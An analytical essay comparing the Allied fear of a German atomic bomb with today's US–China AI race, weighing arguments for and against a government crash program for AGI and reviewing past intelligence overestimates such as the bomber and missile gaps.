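# Lessons for the US–China AI race from the race against a German atomic bomb

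## The race against a German atomic bomb and the AI race it is compared with

The United States and Britain built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, in a program that became the Manhattan Project. Many of the scientists who pressed for it were refugees from Hitler, and they feared most that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany never made a comparable attempt. By early 1942 its army had judged that the research could not affect the outcome of the war, and the German work stayed small until the end. Even so, the historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), finds it difficult to imagine Washington putting so much money and manpower into such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. He concludes that without that threat, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945.

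People now cite the race against a German atomic bomb in arguments about artificial intelligence, particularly over whether the United States should race China to the most advanced systems. Both cases depend on a race claim, a statement that a named rival is trying to reach a given capability first and may succeed. The usual response is a crash program, which some authors call a "sprint". This is a state-backed effort to reach one technology as fast as possible, with money and staff that would otherwise go elsewhere.

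### Why a bomb needed an industry

Just before Christmas 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, fired neutrons at uranium and found that some of the nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. Neutrons, which are found in atomic nuclei, have no charge, so the positively charged nucleus does not repel them. In this process, called fission, the products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, that a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, each of which may split another nucleus. If every fission sets off two more, 81 doublings lead to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. A bomb lets this chain reaction grow unchecked, while a reactor, which wartime physicists called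 a "pile", holds it steady, so that each fission leads on average to one more.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of the mixture, can sustain a bomb's explosive reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical processes and differ in mass by little more than one percent, so an enrichment plant has to use a physical method that separates them slightly at each step, and repeat that step many times. This looked hopeless at first. According to Gosling, a 1940 laboratory spectrometer, which sorts atoms by bending their paths with a magnet, would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram.

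Plutonium offered a way around this. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a reactor, it turns in stages into plutonium, which fissions even more readily than uranium-235 and can be separated from the uranium chemically. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the yield at only about three-quarters of a gram per day for each megawatt of reactor power. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6.3 kilograms, so the three 250-megawatt reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, together needed about 11 days to make enough for one bomb. The used fuel was so radioactive that workers had to separate the plutonium by remote control, behind thick concrete.

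The Manhattan Project was therefore very large. In July 1944 the construction camp at Hanford housed 45,000 people. By the end of the war the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was using close to one percent of the electricity generated in the United States.

### The Allied program, 1939–1945

None of this was clear in the summer of 1939, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had emigrated to America, helped Albert Einstein draft a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, dated 2 August, Einstein (1939) called a chain reaction almost certain in the near future and a bomb conceivable "though much less certain". He thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. The letter's only evidence about Germany, given in its last paragraph, was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines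 it had taken over, and that a research institute in Berlin, where the son of a senior German official worked, was repeating some of the American experiments.

Einstein's requests were also modest. He asked for a trusted person to keep the government in touch with the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and some money for university laboratories, preferably from private donors. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons from the case for AI, describes the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project, but the letter did not propose a program on the scale of the one that followed. Roosevelt heard the letter's main points in October and set up a committee, and the government spent its first $6,000 in February 1940. According to Gosling, Roosevelt acted because he believed the United States could not risk letting only Hitler have such bombs.

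The case for urgency came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for an explosion through fast neutrons. Their paper for the British government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), described a weapon as powerful as about 1,000 tons of dynamite. Although they said they did not feel competent to discuss strategy, they also made a strategic argument that people still make about other technologies.

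Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone else had had the same idea, but the data behind it had been published, so "it is quite conceivable that Germany is, in fact, developing this weapon". Finding out would be difficult, since the separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention. They thought that no shelter would help against a German bomb, and that the most effective reply would be a threat to use a similar one. Separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb. They therefore thought Britain should start as soon as possible.

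This is the worst-case assumption, which means planning as if the rival had advanced as far as the evidence allows. It is hard to fault for March 1940, when Britain was at war with the country where fission had been discovered. Still, the conclusion depends heavily on two guesses about engineering, how large the plants would be and how long the work would take, and both were far too low. The plants turned out to be enormous, and more than five years passed between the memorandum and the first test. Frisch and Peierls put the critical size, the least amount that will explode, at about a pound, but Oak Ridge had to produce about 70 kilograms to supply one bomb. Both mistakes made waiting look more dangerous than it was, because spies would have had years to look for a plant the size of a town.

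Frisch and Peierls also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realized that separating uranium isotopes would make a bomb possible. They listed things to check, including German purchases of uranium abroad and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best separation method.

Their memorandum led the British government to set up a group of scientists under the code name MAUD. In July 1941 a draft of the group's report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard. Two American reviews that year had given Bush little to act on, and the first put a bomb no earlier than 1945. The British scientists were much more definite, estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in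 about two years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) records that Conant turned the race claim into a policy that September: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible on research and development and to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost. Production would need a further order from the president, although popular accounts often treat this meeting as the decision to build the bomb. This caution ended after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on the United States. In March 1942 Bush wrote that a bomb was possible in 1944 if the work moved faster, and Roosevelt answered that time was very much of the essence.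 In May the project's scientific leaders recommended pursuing four different ways of making bomb material at once, since they could not tell which would work.

The US Army took charge that summer, and in September gave command to Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon. On 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of 400 tons of graphite with uranium set inside it. The pile produced half a watt. The day before, Groves had instructed the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. These dates support Gosling's view that no single decision created the American bomb. The commitment grew in steps, and each step made the next one easier to take.

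The danger of a German bomb had passed by the time the plants delivered bomb material in 1945. On 23 April, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the weapon's purpose was "winning the present war more quickly", and he hoped that an American lead would also make the future safer. Germany surrendered two weeks later. The Americans tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July, then dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

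### What Allied leaders believed, and what was true

According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the Manhattan Project's scientists and administrators firmly believed for most of the war that they were in a race with Germany, and many thought they were losing. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes a belief, which lasted until 1944, that the German project was significantly ahead. The Americans also feared that Germany might use radioactive material as a poison. They thought Germany was probably making reactors, which would also produce this material, according to Wellerstein's *Fears of a German dirty bomb* (2013).

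The table compares these beliefs with the German record. Its sources are Popp and colleagues, Walker's short overview of the German project and, for the end of the race, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

| Year | What Allied leaders believed about Germany | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Roosevelt heard that Germany was hoarding uranium and repeating American experiments, and would not risk a German monopoly (Einstein; Gosling). | The German army took over a small research group when war broke out. A few dozen scientists worked on uranium in the first two years (Popp and colleagues; Walker). |
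| 1940 | British officials read that a German bomb program was conceivable and would be hard to detect (Frisch and Peierls). | In June German scientists could learn from an American journal that a reactor would produce the element later named plutonium. The army's project did no work on it (Popp and colleagues). |
| 1941 | The physicist Karl Compton warned Bush that Germany was undoubtedly making progress (Gosling). | Researchers gave up their first enrichment method in the autumn. In December came an order to stop research that would not bring results in time for the war (Popp and colleagues). |
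| 1942 | Officials feared that the American effort was behind the German one (Gosling), though Peierls, who followed the German journals, was not greatly alarmed (Popp and colleagues). | The army handed the project to a civilian research council. Research went on, with no industrial program behind it (Walker). |
| 1943 | Leaders still thought Germany might be well ahead (Houghton). | War damage made research difficult and at times impossible (Walker). |
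| 1944 | By November the head of the Allied scientific intelligence mission had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). | Germany had no working reactor. All the uranium metal it made during the war would not have filled the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge (Popp and colleagues). |
| 1945 | Captured laboratories and scientists removed the last doubts (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). | The last German reactor experiment, in the spring, fell short of a working reactor (Popp and colleagues; Walker). |

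Historians disagree about how far apart the two sides were in the first half of 1942, when the Americans were committing themselves to building a bomb. Walker says the two projects were comparable until that summer, with similar results. In *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, the physicist Cameron Reed (2025) rejects this for bomb physics. He argues that by November 1941 British and American scientists had studied the critical mass, the force of the explosion and how to set it off, and that the Germans had done nothing to match this. Walker's view has more support on reactors. Reed, writing with Popp and de Klerk, accepts that the two reactor programs ran roughly in parallel until about the middle of 1942, when teams in Leipzig and Chicago both got more neutrons out of a pile than they had put in. The Leipzig pile was much smaller, though, with about 570 kilograms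 of uranium and 140 of heavy water, while the Chicago pile contained some 32,000 kilograms of graphite.

In the spring of 1942, German reactor physicists were roughly level with the Americans. But the guess that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb was wrong, and Germany fell further behind every month as the American plants went up. Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle in Germany was that nobody there wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had nothing on which to base a decision. It has long been disputed whether physicists such as Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German work, would have wanted to write one.

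### The AI race

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train a model by feeding a program enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting its parameters (a very large set of internal numbers, also called weights) until its output is good. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which depends on how many specialized chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run.

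Companies do this work. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Chinese developers have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. The three American companies do not release the weights of their best models.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the phrase may refer to ordinary systems in official documents. There is no agreed test for either AGI or superintelligence, whereas the July 1945 explosion in New Mexico clearly showed that the atomic bomb worked.

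"AI race" can mean two things. In the loose sense, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* mentions with some skepticism, the United States and China are competing to build more powerful systems. That competition has no end point. In the strict sense, each country is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the other, and coming second could be disastrous. Belfield uses the strict sense when he warns of a perceived "AGI gap", the belief that an opponent has a better than 10 percent chance of reaching AGI first. The fear of a German bomb was likewise a fear that an opponent would get there first. Evidence of a race in the loose sense does not settle whether there is one in the strict sense, because Chinese companies could release a strong new model every month without anyone in Beijing having ordered a crash program for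 AGI.

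## How the German bomb is cited for and against a crash program in AI

Four arguments about AI draw on the race against a German bomb. Some people want the United States to copy the Manhattan Project. Others make the narrower point that the Allies acted correctly on what they knew, and that the same caution applies to China. Opponents of a crash program reply that the Allies acted on a false belief, and that Americans could easily make the same mistake. A few critics think the comparison is a poor guide for either side. Much of the disagreement is about whether China is trying to reach AGI first.

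### Copying the Manhattan Project

1. The first country to reach AGI will gain a large advantage over all others.
2. China is trying to get there first and may succeed.
3. A government crash program would get the United States there sooner than its companies would on their own.

So the United States should start a crash program.

Premise 2, that China is racing the United States, needs testing most. If it is false, the United States can take its time and still be first.

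Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He believed superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, because he could not imagine it leaving superintelligence to a startup. He presented this mostly as a forecast, and he also predicted that China's Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort to compete once it understood what AGI meant.

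Aschenbrenner also used the German case, but to draw a lesson about secrecy. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had wrongly ruled graphite out, relied on scarce heavy water. Aschenbrenner thought the German project might have been a much more serious competitor if Fermi had published.

Five months later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan government panel that advises Congress, took up the cause. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and the first on its list of key ones is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, the top priority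 in the system that lets defense orders go ahead of a supplier's other customers. They did not say what the program should cost.

The chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), gives plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. State-led investment in the chip industry since 2014 had passed $150 billion. Government departments aimed to raise national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The commissioners also recalled Project 596, the crash program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964.

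None of this shows a crash program for AGI. The term AGI appears in the report only where the commissioners recommend racing for it. USCC found that China was having "mixed success", while the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models. The commissioners thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own, at least with current technology. This is good evidence of a race in the loose sense that each country is trying to build better AI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg went well beyond this evidence when he told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI.

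The comparison with 1942 is awkward because American officials then feared that they were behind, whereas the commissioners thought their country was ahead and wanted a crash program to keep it there. The commissioners also defined AGI inconsistently. In a single sentence, they described it both as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Anyone running a program to reach AGI first needs to know which of these very different goals to aim for.

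The phrase caught on in the government. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department also posted on social media calling for a "new Manhattan Project", and Common Dreams replied with *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. That November, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up scientific research by giving scientists a shared platform of government supercomputers, data and AI models. A commentary published by CAFE quoted the order's description of the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and asked why the administration had not compared it to the Apollo program or the Human Genome Project. The question is fair, because the mission's stated goal is scientific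 discovery rather than the race to AGI that the Commission had in mind.

### Acting on what nobody could rule out

1. In the early 1940s nobody outside Germany could rule out a German bomb, and a German monopoly would have been catastrophic.
2. When nobody can rule out a catastrophe of that kind, it is right to act as if it were coming.
3. Nobody can rule out that China will reach AGI first, and that would be catastrophic too.

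So the United States should start a crash program, even though China may turn out not to be racing.

The first premise is solid, and Frisch and Peierls had already relied on it in 1940. A reader commenting on Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* objected that Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight. The reader argued that when a rival's intentions are so uncertain, skepticism is not obviously the right response, and people should weigh the possible outcomes. These included a murderous totalitarian regime getting nuclear weapons first and permanently dominating its region, or even becoming a global superpower. Belfield largely agreed and called what the scientists did between 1939 and 1942 defensible.

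Premise 3 needs testing because the comparison between Germany and China depends on it. "Nobody can rule it out" is true of many things. It was a strong consideration in 1940 because Britain was at war with Germany and had few ways of checking. The United States is not at war with China, and it can examine China's many open-weight models. Some doubt will remain however hard analysts look, but it may be much smaller than the doubt Frisch and Peierls faced. How bad it would be for China to build AGI first is a separate question that depends partly on whether AGI would give its owner the kind of power that a monopoly on the bomb would have given Hitler.

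Premise 2 also omits the risk of acting. An early start on the atomic bomb did not make a German attack more likely, but a crash program for AGI might itself cause a catastrophe if its developers hurried and lost control of what they built. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the related point that the assumptions that would justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous.

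A crash program might also provoke rivals. Semafor (2025) reported that in March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two AI executives warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They compared it to seeking a monopoly on nuclear weapons, which countries do not attempt, and expected rivals to respond with sabotage. These objections don't refute the argument from prudence, but anyone who makes it has to consider the dangers of racing as well as the dangers of losing.

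### Learning from a false belief

1. Scientists pressed for the Manhattan Project because they believed Germany was racing for a bomb, and it was not.
2. The project's main effect was therefore to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner.
3. A crash program for AGI that started from a false belief about China would likewise bring AGI sooner, before anyone had made it safe.
4. The belief that China is racing for AGI may well be false.

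So nobody should support a crash program for AGI without being highly confident that a rival has one.

This is the argument of Belfield's 2022 essay for people who work on AI and its risks. Most of them dislike the idea of a race. He worried that, like Szilard and others, they would talk themselves into one anyway once they came to believe that a dangerous opponent might get to AGI first. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US economic output in its peak year, and Belfield calculated that the same share in 2022 would be about $84 billion.

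The most important of his three recommendations is to make sure there is a race before joining it. He listed signs to look for: top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, the location and use of large amounts of computing power, and government spending. Spies might provide information that these signs don't.

He also advised caution when people insist on secrecy. Officials have to keep some things secret, but in his account secrecy also helped false beliefs persist and shut out the people who doubted them. Groves kept scientists out of many decisions about how to use the bomb. People can also stay quiet for fear of losing a security clearance, and a career with it. Belfield added that secrets are glamorous, and people who have just been let in on them may not want to question them.

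Finally, Belfield told scientists not to give up their power too easily. One reader found this puzzling, since Szilard and his colleagues had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield explained that scientists should not join in the talk of a race just because they assume it will happen anyway, when it may not happen without them. They can also leave if they learn there is no race, as Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. He was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project for that reason.

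The argument's first premise agrees with the historical record, but the second is more doubtful. Belfield suggests that the project brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, reasoning that such spending would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Walker judges that there would have been no bomb in the summer of 1945 without the German threat, which fits Belfield's estimate but leaves open whether the bomb would have come in 1948 or 1955. Premise 4 concerns the same fact as the race claim in the case for copying the Manhattan Project, so people who disagree about whether to copy it could settle much of their dispute by finding out what China is doing.

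Readers also pointed out that Belfield had built his essay on two cases that supported his argument, the German bomb and the "missile gap", a false American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. He mentioned only briefly that US officials had once made the opposite mistake, when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield accepted the point, and replied that he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale and was not claiming to know which mistake is more common.

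The lesson also applies to people who have already decided to race. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a US government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. She warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Her example is the Manhattan Project's first test, which some thought carried a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. The example is weak because the test took place two months after Germany surrendered, so a race with Germany cannot explain the decision to accept that risk.

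Hastings-Woodhouse gives a better example from AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, and American technology stocks fell sharply amid talk of a "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that people could have predicted the model's performance from existing trends. She proposes a separate office to track China's progress, using evidence such as data on chip smuggling and data centers' electricity use. She would keep it strictly apart from the teams building AGI, because they would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

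### A sound decision can rest on a false belief

The argument from prudence and the argument from the false belief can both be right about 1941. That autumn, Washington had the British findings and no good evidence that Germany was holding back, so it was reasonable to fear a German bomb and to start work on an American one, even though Germany was not going to build a bomb.

In their 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Christian Ruhl write that American scientists were "surely right" to press for a crash program in 1942, given how little intelligence they had, even though their fears were mistaken. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a buildup that does not suit a state's security needs. In their view, some crash programs start from a mistake without being suboptimal or dangerous.

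The limited research that Roosevelt approved in October 1941 was a cheap response to an uncertain danger. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found no German bomb to fear, yet the far more expensive work of building an American one went on at full speed. There may have been other reasons to continue, such as the war with Japan, but fear of a German bomb no longer justified the work. One of Belfield's readers thought that if there was a tragedy, it was that the work continued anyway.

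The two arguments conflict over AI because they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Suppose the evidence left a one-in-three chance that China was racing for AGI. Someone who reasons from prudence would start a crash program, since nobody has ruled the danger out. Belfield would wait, since a one-in-three chance is far too low to make anyone highly confident. Both could accept every fact about the German project and still disagree. Who is right depends on how much damage an unnecessary program or a late start would do, and on how soon better evidence could arrive.

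### The objection to the comparison itself

1. A precedent is a useful guide only if the two cases are alike in the things that decide the outcome.
2. A government built the atomic bomb in secret, as a weapon for its own use, whereas private companies are building AI to sell to the public.
3. These differences decide what drives the race and who could stop it.

So the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI policy.

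Nobody disputes the second premise. A month before the Commission's report, Daniel Poneman argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the Manhattan Project analogy breaks down quickly, because the main developers, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector. Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, was arguing for more government involvement in AI at the time, so one can reject the Manhattan Project as a model without wanting to leave AI to companies.

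Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, and that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. She thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because in both cases a great deal depends on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a powerful model. But she points out that the harm from AI comes later and less directly, when some of a model's many users use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a race would hardly provide it.

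The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to taking comfort in the comparison between AI and the bomb. He writes that people start from uncertainty, reach for history, and come back with a story with a reassuring ending. With AI, they talk about the Manhattan Project and say much less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks AI differs from the bomb in its political economy, and describes AI as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

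The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects on economic grounds that talk of an arms race treats AI as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, when much of the technology's value may come from its spread through the whole economy.

The third premise is too sweeping, because these differences, though real, matter more to some questions than to others. They count heavily against the idea that a government program would get to AGI much sooner. In 1942 nobody else was going to build enrichment plants, whereas AI companies are already spending enormous sums. The differences also weaken Belfield's advice about the power of scientists, because a few hundred experts can less easily stop the work by leaving when it also depends on investors. But who owns OpenAI matters little to the race claim, which depends on whether Beijing has ordered a crash program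 for AGI. The German case can still show how people went wrong on a question of that kind.

### What had come of the calls by December 2026

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about the Commission's proposal in February 2025, but Congress had not created the program by the autumn of 2026. Gibbons still refers to it as a recommendation, and she describes the heads of private companies as deciding when to release frontier models.

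The Genesis Mission did go ahead, and in December 2025 the Department of Energy announced a first round of about $320 million for it. That is less than 0.5% of the $84 billion a year that Belfield estimated for a Manhattan Project-scale crash program. It is too small and too broad to count as a crash program. China-US Focus also noted that the administration had cut federal research funding significantly while betting heavily on AI, and questioned whether a long-term project could count on steady funding. Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would take charge, and the deadline for that forecast is still a year or two away.

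## How often fears of a rival's weapons program were wrong

Critics fairly objected that Belfield based *Are you really in a race?* on two cases in which Americans overestimated an enemy. One reader said it would be better to check all the relevant cases to see whether people generally overestimate their rivals.

Belfield had meant the essay as a cautionary tale. He agreed that it could not establish a general pattern, because he had not defined which cases counted and had relied mainly on quotations from two books. Two cases are enough for a warning, but anyone judging a claim that a rival is racing would also want to know how often such claims are true. Researchers can now use declassified estimates to check some of the best-known cases.

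### The bomber gap

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. Western observers thought they saw at least 20 and, because some of any fleet is always out of service, estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence at the time, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

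In 1954 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they raised that forecast to 400 Bison jet bombers and also predicted 300 Bears, a slower propeller-driven type. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

In March 1956, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear bombers. Their Bison estimate was close to the 30 that existed that year. Belfield contrasts those 30 with estimates in the hundreds, but the hundreds were a forecast for three years later. The analysts had little evidence about Soviet production plans, so they reasoned that Soviet leaders ought to want a way to hit American nuclear forces before long-range missiles were ready. They also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

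Howard Stoertz, who joined the estimating staff in 1956, recalls in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the expected bombers were not appearing in units and did not seem to be coming out of the factories. By 1958 the forecasts had fallen close to the actual numbers. Belfield says the United States had meanwhile responded by building up its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers, though it is hard to know how many it would have built anyway.

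### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. US agencies took the boast seriously, according to a 1989 review of their forecasts in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

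The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs US intelligence agencies thought were ready to launch, or soon would be. The 1960 figures are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 figures are from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (National Intelligence Estimate 11-8-61, 1961), and the September figures are from the estimate that replaced it, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

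| Date of estimate | Whose view | For 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | State Department | 75–125, possibly 200 | 200–450 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

Writers often misreport the June 1961 estimate of Soviet ICBMs. Belfield's essay says it showed that the Soviet Union had exactly four, against about forty American ones. Belfield and Ruhl's article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also attributes the four to "the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate". Both take the figure from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a defense think tank. But the agencies' joint figure in June was 50 to 100, and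 the intelligence heads of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented from it. The big drop came in September, when the low end of the new estimate allowed for only a few launchers, at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk in northern Russia, where Ellsberg places his four. He may be right about what was there, but four was not the official estimate. Even if the Soviet Union had 25 launchers, the United States was ahead by Ellsberg's count of about forty American missiles.

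In June the analysts had no conclusive evidence that missiles had been deployed, and they had not found the factory that made them. They could watch the test range, where they thought the Soviets were working "at a deliberate pace rather than on a 'crash' basis". Otherwise they relied on their judgment of what Soviet leaders wanted, which they thought was several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They also knew that Soviet officials hid a great deal, even the names of test sites that Western newspapers regularly printed.

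By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the territory most likely to hold ICBMs, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. The analysts now believed that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a better design. The new evidence also strongly supported the June figure for medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most within range of Europe. The agencies' June estimates had therefore been about right for medium-range missiles but four or five times too high for ICBMs.

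Belfield suggests some reasons why overestimates might be more common, including paranoia, caution, and the incentive for armed forces and their suppliers to exaggerate threats to get funding. The missile estimates give some support to the last of these. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had the highest estimate in 1960 and still had the higher one in September 1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, had the lowest and least wrong estimates in 1960.

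The estimates mattered because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted the new American missile force to match the Soviet one in size. Gresham, in an article for Warfare History Network, writes that McNamara depended on figures from Strategic Air Command, whose chief was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number eventually built. Belfield thinks the American crash program brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years, and notes that the program did not slow down when the gap disappeared.

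### Later estimates of Soviet missiles

In the mid-1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake and failed to foresee a massive buildup of Soviet ICBMs. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that they underestimated the number of launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the previous decade, although the error was a much smaller share of the force, which had grown far larger. Another internal review, from 1976, found that the estimates of those years had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build up their forces, however long it took.

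Between 1974 and 1986 the agencies again overestimated the Soviet Union, this time in how fast it would replace old weapons. In 1975 they predicted that it would replace more than 90 percent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent. The CIA review also checked the 17 Soviet weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970. The predicted dates were too early for ten systems, correct for six and too late for one. The reviewers attributed the early dates to a poor understanding of what the Soviet military needed, arms control limits that slowed some programs, and technical problems that delayed others.

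This is the closest thing in the record to a test of forecasts about when a rival will have a new capability, and most of the errors overstated the threat. During this period, American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos and a treaty limited their number, and for most of the 1970s the agencies accurately forecast the total number of missiles and bombers. Better observation helped them much less in predicting how fast Soviet technology would advance.

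### A Soviet mistake about American biological weapons

The Soviet Union also misjudged the United States. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that his country would give up biological weapons, and it then destroyed its stocks and closed the program. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. According to Belfield, this was at least part of why the Soviet Union broke the treaty itself and ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

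The evidence here is weaker than for the missile gap, because Belfield covers the story in one paragraph and cites no Soviet estimate. He also notes that the Soviet program had powerful military and industrial backers with a stake in its growth. They may have found it convenient to believe that the Americans were cheating, so the fear may have been less of a cause than it seems. But if he is right about the fear, a government can truthfully announce that it has dropped out of a race and still not be believed.

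### The Soviet bomb and Iraq

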